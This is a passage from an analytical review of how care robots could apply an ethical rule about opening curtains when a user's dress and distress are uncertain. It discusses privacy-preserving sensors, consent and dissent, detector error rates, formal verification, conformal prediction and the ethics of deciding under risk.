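That last result matters most for the curtain rule. In Troquard and colleagues' programs, a robot opens the curtains only if it has confirmed that the user is dressed. With DRESS as its detector, such a robot would not have exposed anyone with half-worn trousers in this test, but it would have refused to open them for many people who were fully dressed. With the same detector, a robot that kept the curtains closed only when it detected undress would have exposed some of the people with half-worn shirts.

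The volunteers wore the marked clothes over their own T-shirts and shorts, to spare them embarrassment. They were young and could stand up and adjust their clothes themselves. A test on frail people in their own bedrooms, with dim light and unmarked clothes, would be far more informative. Such evidence is missing largely because few people would agree to such an intrusive test.

### Watching someone to protect their privacy

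The undress defeater is meant to protect the user's privacy, but a robot that uses a camera to apply it has to capture images of the user undressed. Even if the curtains stop neighbours from seeing in, those images may go to a server, a log or a remote support team.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) divides privacy into control over one's data, respect for the norms of places such as bathrooms, and the right to refuse or pause a device. A robot can protect one of these while weakening another. The robot that recognises showers turns its camera away, but it also records the date, the time and "Simon is taking a shower" in a text file. After 30 seconds, it asks whether he has finished and keeps its camera turned away if he says no.

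Irisawa and colleagues' robot stops capturing images for two seconds, then has to turn back and take another to find out whether it may look. If someone needs three minutes to change, it could take up to 90 images of them changing. Asking the person, as the shower robot does, is less intrusive as long as they can answer.

*Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance*, a review of research on cameras in the home, describes several studies in which older adults would accept motion sensors or microphones but unanimously rejected cameras. *Eyes on privacy* reports that people want the most privacy for their most intimate activities, which surely include dressing.

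### Depth cameras and thermal sensors

One reply is to use a sensor that records less. In *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, fourteen participants were uncomfortable with an ordinary camera at home, but all participants were more positive about a depth camera, which shows only a silhouette. One would not have minded it in the bedroom because "You can't see what I'm wearing". But an undress detector has to detect what the person is wearing. A loose nightgown would change the silhouette, but a close-fitting vest might look much like bare skin.

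The PrivacyLens camera, described in Popular Science's *This camera turns people into stick figures to preserve privacy*, uses body heat to find a person and replaces them with a stick figure before the image leaves the device. Anyone who later sees the image can follow the person's posture but can't see whether they are dressed.

Thermal sensors are more promising in principle, because bare skin is usually warmer than the outside of a jumper. *TADAR* (2024) reports that its low-resolution thermal sensor works best on bare skin and that clothing can affect the signal. But the system was designed to detect people whatever they are wearing, and it largely does, whereas an undress test has to distinguish bare skin from clothing. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal fall detector that detected all 25 falls that volunteers simulated while showering. Its one false alarm came from hot water on the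 floor. An undress detector would also have to cope with hot water, as well as radiators and clothes warmed by the body.

Another approach is to infer undress without observing the body. Sidibé and Gersey (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Bathroom Monitoring for Elderly Emergencies Using PIR and LiDAR Sensors*, used motion and laser distance sensors to track when someone enters a bathroom, sits down, leaves or stops moving. A robot with that information could assume that anyone in the bathroom is undressed. This would not work in a bedroom, where people spend time both dressed and undressed. A dressing robot could keep track of which clothes it has put on or taken off, but it would not notice if the user removed a cardigan on their own.

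If no sensor except an ordinary camera is accurate enough, the robot could classify each image on board, store the result as "dressed" or "undressed", and delete the image. This would protect the user's data, but some people would still object to the camera. In *Shapes of You?*, Offermann, Wilkowska and colleagues (2023) showed 161 people home video in which the person was blurred, pixelated, greyed out or replaced by an avatar. Participants liked the avatar best, but their acceptance of video monitoring was rather low overall.

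Asking for consent doesn't fully resolve the privacy problem, because the people who most need a care robot's help may be the least able to decide whether it should watch them. *Multimodal Signal Processing and Learning Aspects of Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), which describes a bathing robot with colour and depth cameras, raises the concern that these may infringe privacy, especially when an older person's mental health deteriorates.

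### What consent requires

A good enough picture may show whether a person is undressed, but consent is something a person does, and it is valid only if she has the relevant information, is capable of making the decision and agrees voluntarily. Consent also covers only particular acts, so a woman who lets the robot put on her blouse has not agreed to open curtains or to a video call with the support team. She can also withdraw her consent while the robot is dressing her.

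A microphone picks up only the word that expresses a decision, but valid consent also depends on the person's capacity to make that decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. Someone who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity. A man with dementia may therefore be able to decide about his shirt but not his finances, and his decision about the shirt may be valid even if he soon forgets the conversation.

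Voluntariness is even harder to observe. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, an interview study on assistive technology for dementia, a family carer expected a man to accept clothing suggestions more readily from a smart hanger than from the person caring for him. That could make mornings easier, and he may well prefer it, but if people tend to go along with a machine, their agreement is weaker evidence of what they want.

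### Assent, dissent and resistance to care

People who may lack the capacity to consent can still show what they want. Assent is their agreement, such as holding out an arm for a sleeve. Dissent is their refusal, which may be a word, a turned head or a clenched fist. An adult's assent does not replace consent if they lack capacity. In England and Wales, carers must then act in the person's best interests and take their wishes and feelings into account.

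A person's refusal can carry legal weight even if they could not have given valid consent. When the Mental Capacity Act allows research on people who cannot consent, researchers may not do anything to which the person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", except to protect the person from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. This provision covers research, not everyday care.

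The ALMI robot's fall rule, from Calinescu and colleagues, tests for assent but not dissent. If the robot reports no assent, the person could have refused, stayed silent, not heard the question or be unconscious. Separate values for assent and dissent would at least distinguish a refusal from silence.

Nurses can record dissent with the Resistiveness to Care Scale, which lists behaviours such as pulling away, pushing away, turning away and saying no. Trained observers can probably agree quite well about whether someone pulled away, as O'Connor and colleagues' observers did about pacing. Agreeing on what the person is resisting is harder. A man who pulls his arm back may not want the shirt, may not want this carer, or may have a sore shoulder. Care staff judged residents' pain poorly in Hussain and colleagues' data, so they could easily mistake pain for refusal.

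Nobody can easily check how often carers read these signs correctly, because the people whose signs are hardest to read often cannot explain afterwards what they meant.

### Mishearing yes and no

Robots are best equipped to detect agreement when it is spoken, but speech recognisers work better for some people than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved since then, but a weak voice, slurred speech after a stroke, a strong accent or missing dentures can still make speech harder to recognise.

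A word error rate doesn't measure how often a speech recogniser mistakes a refusal for agreement. If it transcribes "I do not want that" as "I do want that", it has made one error in five words and reversed the meaning. It could also get most of a long answer wrong and still get the "no" at the start right. A developer would need to measure directly how often the recogniser turns refusals into agreement, using people who speak like the robot's users.

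The harm also depends on how often someone refuses. Suppose a robot misclassifies 1% of refusals as agreement. It will override a user who refuses twice a day about once every 50 days, and one who refuses ten times a day about once every 10 days. If the second user has slurred speech and the robot misclassifies 10% of her refusals, it will override her about once a day. An average over all answers, most of which are probably "yes", would hide these differences.

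Even when a speech recogniser identifies a word correctly, the word may not be what the speaker meant. Some people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, say "yes" when they mean "no". Head gestures can also mislead, because essential tremor can make a person's head nod or shake, and in Bulgaria a nod traditionally means "no".

### Silence

When a robot asks, "May I open your blouse?" and the user says nothing, a yes-or-no detector has to put her silence in the same category whether she is thinking, is asleep, didn't hear the question, or is refusing in the only way she can.

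Under US federal rules on research with children, a child's failure to object does not count as assent without active agreement. The same principle seems right for an intimate act such as undressing someone, so a robot should not go ahead if the person doesn't answer. But it shouldn't record the silence as a refusal either, because it would then have no reason to ask again more loudly or check whether the person is awake.

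### A polite "yes" without understanding

A user might say "yes, dear" to everything. If the speech recogniser transcribes her words perfectly and the detector reports agreement, an accuracy test would count this as a success. A better microphone would not solve the problem, which is that she may have no idea what she has agreed to.

Clinicians often check that a patient understands by asking her to explain in her own words what is going to happen, a method called teach-back. A robot could do a simple version by asking, "What am I going to help you with?" It could also ask a question whose sensible answer is "no", such as whether she wants to wear her coat in bed. If she agrees to that too, her other answers are less informative. However, someone who struggles to find words might fail the first check even though she understands, and repeated trick questions would be patronising.

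### A "yes" followed by pulling away

A man might agree to put on a shirt, then jerk his arm back when the robot reaches his elbow. If the robot checks for agreement only at the start, it would still treat his "yes" as valid.

The dressing robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) pauses when the force on the garment passes a threshold, and the user can tell it to slow down or abort. But it treats high force as a sign that the garment has snagged. It then either asks the user for help through a chatbot or adjusts its path and tries to continue. A man pulling his arm away could produce much the same force as a sleeve caught on his elbow, so the robot might respond to his refusal by adjusting its path and continuing to dress him.

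The robot should pause when the man pulls his arm away, whether he is withdrawing consent or only flinching at a cold metal gripper, and it should find out which before continuing. It could ask, "Shall I stop?", and look for other evidence, such as whether the arm moved before the force rose. If he pulls away again after the robot has asked, a refusal is much more likely.

### Consent given yesterday

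Users would not tolerate a robot that asked for permission before every movement, so designers will want it to remember some answers. How long an answer should last depends on what it was about. A user might reasonably agree once to have the robot fetch her slippers every morning, but agreement to be undressed should probably cover only that occasion.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* describes consent as "rarely a one-time event", because users' cognition changes, staff rotate and relatives visit. Suppose a woman agreed yesterday that the robot could help her change with the door open. The robot's record of her "yes" is accurate, but nobody else was there when she gave it, and today her grandson is in the hall. The robot would need a record of what she agreed to and who was present, and it would need to detect that something relevant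 had changed.

She may also have forgotten that she agreed. If she objects when the robot starts, yesterday's recording can show that she said yes then, but not that she consents now.

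## Mathematical models of controllers that represent uncertainty

Most detectors produce a score before they produce a yes or no, and a rule with yes-or-no conditions discards that score. A controller, the software that chooses the robot's actions, could instead use a degree of truth ("the user is 0.8 dressed"), a probability ("there is a 30% chance that the user is distressed") or a set ("the user is either calm or highly distressed"). Assadi and Inverardi applied degrees of truth to the curtain rule in a worked example but did not run a trial. The tests of probabilities and sets described below come from driving, airport taxiing, robot navigation and acted speech, not from care.

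### Degrees of dress

In Assadi and Inverardi's method, the user scores kinds of clothing by how far each one counts as being dressed. Their imaginary user gives these scores:

| Clothing | Score |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Skirt or trousers | 0.5 |
| Top | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat, belt or tie | 0.1 |
| Jewellery, sunglasses or watch | 0 |

She also sets a threshold of 0.8 for counting someone as dressed. The method takes the highest score within each kind of clothing and adds these scores together, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. A shirt and trousers score 0.9, which counts as dressed. A bare-chested man in trousers scores 0.5, which counts as undressed.

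The algorithm printed in the paper does not quite do this. Its loop runs once per garment but needs two passes to count one garment and move on to the next. If someone wore only a shirt and trousers, the algorithm would count the trousers, stop at 0.5 and classify the person as undressed. If the person also wore socks, the loop would run a third time and count the shirt. This is probably a slip, because the paper's formula adds the scores.

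The scores are a good way to deal with vagueness because nobody has to find a definition of "undressed" that suits everyone. A user who would hate to be seen in a nightgown can give it 0.3. But the scheme treats a garment as either on or off, while a dressing robot works mostly with garments that are half on, so a nightgown bunched around the user's shoulders would still score 0.8.

A degree of dress also differs from the robot's confidence in what its camera shows. Suppose the room is dim and there is a 60% chance that the user is wearing a nightgown, which scores 0.8, and a 40% chance that she is holding a sheet, which scores 0. Her average score is 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 for a man who is plainly wearing only trousers. Switching on the light would help the robot tell whether she is wearing a nightgown, but it wouldn't change the man's score because the robot can already see what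 he is wearing.

Assadi and Inverardi prefer degrees to probabilities because socks are more likely than a sundress in winter, yet only the sundress makes someone fully dressed. That is true, but it compares how often people wear a garment with how much the garment counts toward being dressed. A robot needs to represent both how much a nightgown counts and how likely the user is to be wearing one.

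### A distress score from vital signs

For distress, the method combines the user's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate:

1. It converts each vital sign into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high", and age into degrees of "young", "middle-aged" and "old". A value between two bands belongs partly to each.
2. It applies rules such as "if the user is old, and blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are high, then distress is high". The weight of each rule, *w*, is the smallest of its four degrees.
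3. Each rule has an output, *D*, of 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The distress score is the weighted average, Σ*wD* ÷ Σ*w*.
4. If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only if the score is above 0.6.

In the example, the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi do not report the vital signs that produced this score or compare any scores with people's own reports of distress. The four inputs have three levels each, so someone has to choose an output for each of 81 combinations. The paper includes only one of these 81 rules.

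The authors set the threshold at 0.6 because, they say, high distress dominates above it. By their own formula, however, when no low-distress rule applies, the medium and high rules have equal weight at a score of 0.65. At 0.635, the medium rules have 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot in the example would have kept the curtains closed.

The threshold also brings back the sharp cutoff that fuzzy logic was supposed to soften. The robot keeps the curtains closed at a score of 0.60 and opens them at 0.61, although nobody could tell apart two users with those scores. Any choice between two actions needs a cutoff. The score could be more useful for actions that come in degrees, such as how far to open the curtains, but the paper treats opening as all or nothing.

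The heart-rate bands are a more serious problem. For a 40-year-old, the "medium" band runs from 90 to 153 beats per minute, and a rate is fully "high" only above 180. The medium band's limits are exactly 50% and 85% of 180, a common estimate of maximum heart rate at that age (220 minus age). People use this range to judge how hard they are exercising. A frightened 40-year-old sitting on the bed with a heart rate of 140 would therefore count as medium. Since a rule's weight is the smallest degree to which any of its conditions is met, every rule that requires a high heart rate would have no weight.

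Other bands could fix this, but vital signs would still be an indirect guide to distress. Fever raises both temperature and heart rate, so a calm user with flu might get a high score.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Probabilities can represent the errors that degrees of truth leave out. A simple method uses a detector's confusion matrix to calculate how often the whole robot will break a requirement. The calculation uses a Markov chain, which is a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to each of the others.

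*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes a method that holds the true situation fixed. For each state of the machine, the method goes through every report the detector might give, looks up how the controller would respond, and adds the probability of that report to the probability of the corresponding move. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability that the machine meets a formal requirement.

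The paper's example is a simulated car that must stop just before a stretch of pavement if there is a pedestrian on it, and must not stop there otherwise. The detector recognises a pedestrian 10 times out of 15, and otherwise reports an object or an empty pavement. A car that never goes faster than one cell per step can stop at once, so only the last report matters, and it stops correctly 67% of the time. A car that starts at ten cells per step must also slow down on each of the nine steps before the last report. It slows down if the detector reports a pedestrian or an object, which has a probability of 12/15 at each step. Its chance of stopping correctly is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895 instead of 0.0895.) Both cars have the same detector, so the detector's error rate alone would be a poor guide to how often either car stops correctly.

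The same recipe works for the curtain rule. Take a calm, undressed user who keeps asking until the curtains open, and suppose again that each refusal makes 30% of calm users highly distressed and that they stay distressed. With the illustrative error rates, each request has these possible results:

| User before the request | Opens, user calm | Stays closed, user calm | Stays closed, user distressed | Opens, user distressed |
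|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 14.5% | 59.85% | 25.65% | 0% |
| Distressed | 0% | 0% | 19% | 81% |

One requirement might be that the robot never exposes a calm user. Each request has a 40.15% chance of moving the user out of the "calm and closed" state, including a 14.5% chance of exposure. The chance that the robot eventually breaks the requirement is therefore 14.5 ÷ 40.15, or about 36%. The other 64% of users become distressed first, and the robot then opens the curtains as the rule requires. Stakeholders might find the 64% more troubling than the 36%, and a table of detector errors would not have shown it.

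As before, this assumes that errors are independent from one request to the next, which they probably aren't for the same user.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the detector's settings. When the detector caught more pedestrians, the car stopped more often for them, but also for objects and empty pavements. No setting was best for every requirement. Setting a distress detector's threshold involves the same trade-off.

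### Generating a controller from the model

If a model can predict how a controller will behave, a computer can search for a controller whose predicted behaviour is acceptable. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, DeepDECS. According to the project page, *DeepDECS*, the method uses verification techniques for neural networks to capture how uncertain their classifications are, and builds the controller from the result. The University of York's *Demonstrator project publishes new method for assuring safety of autonomous systems* explains that the method is needed because neither ordinary software verification nor verification of the network alone can guarantee how the complete system will behave.

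Fan and Lin (2025) extend DeepDECS in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*. In their example, a robot follows a path across a grid while another robot sometimes crosses it. At each step, a neural network predicts whether they will collide, and the controller decides whether to move or wait. The network missed 10 of 210 collisions in the test data and gave false alarms in 290 of 2,290 harmless cases. Fan and Lin put these rates into a Markov chain, leaving the controller's probability of moving after each prediction unset. They then had a model checker try many values and kept the safest controller that finished within 15 units of time on average. Its predicted chance of avoiding a collision was 93.5%, and its average time was 11.9 units.

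For the curtain rule, the blank could be the probability, *q*, that the robot opens the curtains when it detects undress and high distress. The original rule sets *q* to 1. With the illustrative rates, and with the rest of the rule unchanged, the two errors for undressed users are:

calm user exposed = 0.05 + 0.095*q*

distressed user refused = 0.95 × (1 − 0.8*q*)

If stakeholders capped the exposure rate for calm users at 10%, the best value of *q* would be about 0.53. The robot would open the curtains after roughly half of its distress reports, chosen at random, and would refuse 55% of distressed users instead of 19%. With a cap of 5%, *q* would have to be 0, so the distress defeater would never apply.

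Both results meet the numerical limit, but neither is what the stakeholders agreed to. A random controller might be acceptable for a robot waiting at a crossing. In a care home, it would treat two residents in the same state differently for no reason that anyone could explain to them. Designers could forbid random choices, which would leave only 0 and 1. They would also have to choose the limits, which depend on how bad each error is.

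### When the error rates are uncertain

An error rate measured on a few people is an estimate. Suppose the distress detector's 10% false-alarm rate comes from 5 false alarms among 50 calm people. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 22%. The robot's chance of exposing a calm, undressed user could therefore be from about 8% to 26%, even if the undress detector's error rate is known exactly. With 50 false alarms among 500 people, the range for that chance would narrow to 12% to 17%.

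Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, model a detector's detection rate as a range. They group situations into bins, for example by distance from an obstacle, and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. They then widen each interval, because a detector may work better at one end of a bin than at the other. The model checker returns a lowest and a highest probability of safety instead of a single figure.

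They tested this on an automatic braking system in a driving simulator. The car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so it was safe about 34% of the time. Their range contained the true figure for every bin width they tried, whereas predictions from a model with a single estimated rate per bin never did. However, the ranges can be wide, especially with large bins.

Care situations would also need to be divided into bins, perhaps by stage of dressing, because the detector may work well while the user is choosing a shirt and badly while the shirt is over her head. A developer would then need enough recordings from each stage, taken from many people. Minutes recorded from the same person are not independent tests, and a confidence interval that counts them as independent will be too narrow.

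### Sets with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction replaces a detector's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It works with any detector that gives a probability for each label. Suppose a developer wants the set to be right at least 90% of the time and has 99 new recordings that people have labelled "calm" or "distressed":

1. For each recording, subtract the probability that the detector gave to the correct label from 1. A high result means that the detector did badly.
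2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. The position comes from (99 + 1) × 0.90. Suppose this result is 0.7.
3. For a new user, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

If the detector gives a new user an 85% chance of distress, the set contains only "distressed", but at 55% it contains both labels. *EmoRouter* (2026) applies the technique to emotion recognition and explains that a single label indicates a confident prediction, while a larger set indicates ambiguity.

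The guarantee works because, if the new user is like the people in the recordings, her result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds even if the detector is bad or its probabilities are uncalibrated, although a bad detector produces larger sets.

Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, show how large prediction sets can get. To detect road rage, they trained five neural networks on recordings of professional actors. The networks identified the right emotion out of six only 32% to 43% of the time. To contain the right emotion 90% of the time, the sets had to include an average of about 4 to 4.6 of the six labels. Sets this large accurately reflect the networks' uncertainty, but a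 robot could seldom use them to apply the curtain rule.

The guarantee is also an average over all users. If only 5% of users are distressed, a detector that always returns the set "calm" is right 95% of the time and meets a 90% target without ever detecting distress. The developer can prevent this by calibrating separately on distressed people. This requires at least 9 examples of distress for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee, ideally from people who were also getting dressed.

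### A shield for the curtain rule

A shield is software that blocks unsafe actions before a robot carries them out. Earlier shields mostly assumed perfect perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines a shield with conformal prediction, which produces a set of states the robot might be in. The shield permits an action only if it is allowed in every state in that set.

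Applied to the curtain rule, this gives:

| What the robot can establish | Permitted action |
|---|---|
| Dressed, distress unresolved | Open |
| Highly distressed, dress unresolved | Open |
| Undressed and calm | Refuse and explain |
| Undressed, distress unresolved | None |
| Calm, dress unresolved | None |
| Nothing | None |

According to the table, the robot can ignore uncertainty about whether a dressed user is distressed, or whether a distressed user is dressed. But if it can't tell whether an undressed user is highly distressed, the rule requires closed curtains in one case and open curtains in the other, so no action is permitted in both. Scarbro and colleagues call this being "stuck".

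A weak detector could leave the robot with no permitted action most of the time. The illustrative distress detector misses 20% of distressed users. Suppose the set must include "distressed" for at least 90% of them. If the detector gives only a yes or no, every report of "calm" must produce a set containing both labels. The robot would then have no permitted action for 90% of the calm users it correctly identified as undressed. A detector with graded scores should do better, because only its less confident reports would need both labels.

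Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield in a simulation in which a small wheeled robot represented an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to place the robot in one of 15 positions. They tried sets with coverage of 95%, 99% and 99.5% over as many as 30 steps. Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. At 95%, the robot completed more runs than one whose shield used only the network's most likely position. At 99% and 99.5%, it often completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

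An aircraft that gets stuck can stop and wait for a person to take over. If a care robot does nothing, the curtains stay closed, which has the same effect as refusing without explanation, so the robot needs a fallback. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading, halting or alerting a human operator, but they do not study which to choose. A care robot could also ask the user how she feels.

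A better fallback might be an action that is acceptable whether or not the user is distressed. For example, the robot could offer her a dressing gown and open the curtains once she has it on. If she accepts, the robot no longer needs to estimate how distressed she is. If she declines, the problem remains, and someone must have decided in advance which error the robot should risk.

### "Unknown" as an answer

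The formal language for SLEEC rules has no value for "cannot tell", but such a value is standard in runtime verification, the study of how to check a system while it runs. In Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor returns "true" if a property holds in every course of events that fits its observations so far, "false" if it holds in none, and "?" otherwise.

Designers could give distress the same three values and add a clause to the curtain rule that requires the robot to ask the user if she is undressed and her distress is unknown. The rule would then specify what the robot must do in each case. Designers would still have to choose how much evidence is enough to change "unknown" to "calm" or "distressed", because real sensors rarely rule anything out completely.

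Waiting for more evidence does not always help. Bollig describes a system that produces the same observations with and without a fault, so the monitor can never detect it. Similarly, a robot that relies on movement and sound might never detect that a person is frightened if they keep still and silent. In another of Bollig's examples, the monitor can always detect the fault eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Someone might be upset for several minutes before it shows, but Getir Yaman and colleagues' robot has only 30 seconds to refuse.

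Unlike watching for longer, asking a question can produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, but it helps only people who can answer.

### Whether calibration data resemble use

Calculations based on error rates or conformal sets assume that the test data resemble the situations in which the robot will work. Conformal prediction specifically assumes exchangeability, which means that changing the order of the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. If this assumption fails, the formal guarantee no longer holds, and the failure may not be visible from the calculation itself.

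Fan and Lin show how much can go wrong. When they changed the distribution of situations that their robot met, the network caught only 8% of collisions, down from 95%. The predicted chance of avoiding a collision fell from 93.5% to 78.8%, although the controller was exactly the same. They then ran simulations of about 150,000 steps, using a network trained on a deliberately narrow set of examples:

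| | Correct predictions | Collisions avoided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 69% | 78.6% | 11.8 |
| Random guesses | 50% | 81.2% | 14.3 |
| Network retrained during use | 86% | 90.5% | 11.9 |

The original network was right more often than random guesses, but the robot was less safe using it. This is probably because random guesses predicted more collisions and so made the robot wait more, as the longer average time suggests. A distress detector could likewise become more accurate overall while missing more of the people the distress defeater protects.

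Pooling test results from different conditions can hide how badly a detector performs in some of them. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied a network that helps an aircraft follow a taxiway. The network was correct about the aircraft's heading in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. In their model of the whole system, the worst-case chance of straying too far from the centre line was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. When they pooled the images, it was 31%, far too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. They recommend a separate confusion matrix for each condition. For a dressing robot, the conditions might include lamplight, daylight and a garment over the user's face.

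Yu and colleagues found the same weakness in conformal prediction. They calibrated it on one collection of acted speech and tested it on another, with different speakers and recording conditions. Its prediction sets contained the right emotion less often than the target rate. Their modified method, which calibrates in small batches, restored the target rate in that test but doesn't limit the size of the sets. For some networks, reaching a 90% target on the second collection required including all four of its emotions in every set, so the sets gave no information.

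A robot's own behaviour can also make its calibration data out of date. Scarbro and colleagues collected their first calibration images without the shield, but the shield changes how the robot moves and so changes the images its camera records. They propose collecting new data with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave open whether this would give the guarantee they want. The curtain rule has the same problem, because refusals change how many users are distressed.

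Recalibrating during use is harder in care than on a test track. Fan and Lin's robot can check its predictions by observing whether a collision happened. A care robot that mistakes a distressed user for a calm one may never be corrected unless the user or a carer reports the mistake.

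## Ethical arguments about acting on an uncertain condition

A robot that can't tell whether an undressed user is highly distressed may open the curtains on someone who is calm, or keep them closed for someone the distress exception was meant to help. If more evidence doesn't settle the matter, somebody has to decide which mistake to risk. One approach is to weigh the harm of each mistake by its probability. Critics reply that some wrongs, such as undressing a person who has refused, should not be weighed this way.

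### Weighing the two mistakes

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, these values can represent the strength of any reasons for or against an outcome, not just those based on welfare. Such reasons could include privacy.

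For the curtain rule, it is easier to count harms. Suppose an undressed user has asked for open curtains. Let *p* be the probability that she is highly distressed, *c*₁ the harm of exposing her if she is calm, and *c*₂ the harm of refusing her if she is distressed. If the right action counts as zero harm, then:

expected cost of opening = (1 − *p*) × *c*₁

expected cost of refusing = *p* × *c*₂

Opening is better when *p* × *c*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, which rearranges to:

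*p* > *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

With the illustrative detector used earlier, a report of distress at the first request is correct about 30% of the time. Whether that is enough depends on the two harms:

| | Threshold | Cost of opening | Cost of refusing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure four times as bad (*c*₁ = 4, *c*₂ = 1) | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Refusal four times as bad (*c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 4) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Open |

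The curtain rule has no threshold, so the robot opens the curtains on any report of distress. With this detector, about 30% of the reports are correct at the first request, so opening the curtains then is better only if refusing a distressed user is at least 2.3 times as bad as exposing a calm one (0.7 ÷ 0.3). At the second request, about 77% of the reports are correct. People who think exposure is twice as bad as refusal, which gives a threshold of 0.67, should therefore want the robot to refuse after the first report and open the curtains after the second, even if the detector gives the same output both times.

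In the formula, *c*₁ and *c*₂ have to be differences between the harm of the wrong action and the harm of the right one, because opening the curtains exposes a distressed user too, and refusing also frustrates a calm one. Suppose exposure does 3 units of harm to anyone, while refusal does 4 to a distressed user and 1 to a calm one. Then *c*₁ is 3 − 1 = 2 and *c*₂ is 4 − 3 = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.67. A designer could easily enter 3 and 4 instead, which would give a threshold of 0.43 and make the robot open the curtains too readily.

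The same method works when the robot is unsure about clothing. If exposing a calm user is ten times as bad as refusing a dressed one, the robot should refuse a calm user whenever the probability that she is undressed is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, so it should refuse even when it is 90% sure she is dressed.

Townsend and colleagues might object to putting both harms on one scale. They deliberately leave their principles unranked and hold that people can reasonably judge which matters more in a given context without a common unit of measurement. That may be true, but any cutoff still implies a ratio between the two harms. If a robot opens the curtains at probabilities above *t*, its designers have in effect treated exposure as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as refusal. A cutoff of 0.6 makes it 1.5 times as bad. Stakeholders can say whether they accept that number even if they would never have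 proposed one themselves.

No single ratio will suit every home. Under another of Townsend and colleagues' rules, the robot must close the curtains before dressing someone unless the room is on the third floor or above. Where nobody can see in, *c*₁ is close to zero and so is the threshold.

### Wrongs that some people refuse to trade

Many people who would accept this calculation in a decision about curtains would reject it in a decision about touching someone. If a woman has refused to let a robot undress her, it seems irrelevant that going ahead would keep the morning on schedule. Deontological theories try to explain this judgment with constraints, which are reasons against a type of act that hold even when the act would prevent more acts of the same type. An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences.

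Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists should not multiply probabilities by values. Multiplying makes sense if the aim is to produce as much of something as possible, but a duty not to lie has no such aim. He asks whether, if lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, a one-in-ten risk of lying expresses a tenth of the disrespect. Similarly, a carer who ignores a one-in-ten chance that a woman has refused seems to commit a different wrong, recklessness about her refusal, rather than a tenth of an assault.

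Tenenbaum holds that risk changes what kind of act someone performs. Killing a person, endangering him and exposing him to a trivial risk are different acts, and different rules apply to them. Probability does not fully determine which of these acts someone has performed. Tenenbaum says he shoots so badly that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a man he fired at from ten metres, yet only the shooting would count as endangering someone.

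Even an absolute rule has to cover cases where nobody is sure whether it applies. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers. If any chance of a violation makes an act wrong, a robot could never dress anyone, because there is always some chance that it has misheard. If an act is wrong only when it is certain to break the rule, the rule would almost never apply. The third answer is to set a threshold, such as a ban on undressing someone when the chance that she has refused is above 1%. This is the most practical answer, though critics ask why the limit should be 1% and not 0.5% or 2%.

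### Permissible acts that add up to a forbidden one

Smith and Jackson (2006) raised a more serious problem for thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Under his moral theory, he must kill deliberate attackers to defend others, but must never kill someone who is a threat by accident. He doesn't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

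Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so he may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately might avoid the contradiction, but a single shot that killed both skiers would exceed the threshold, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

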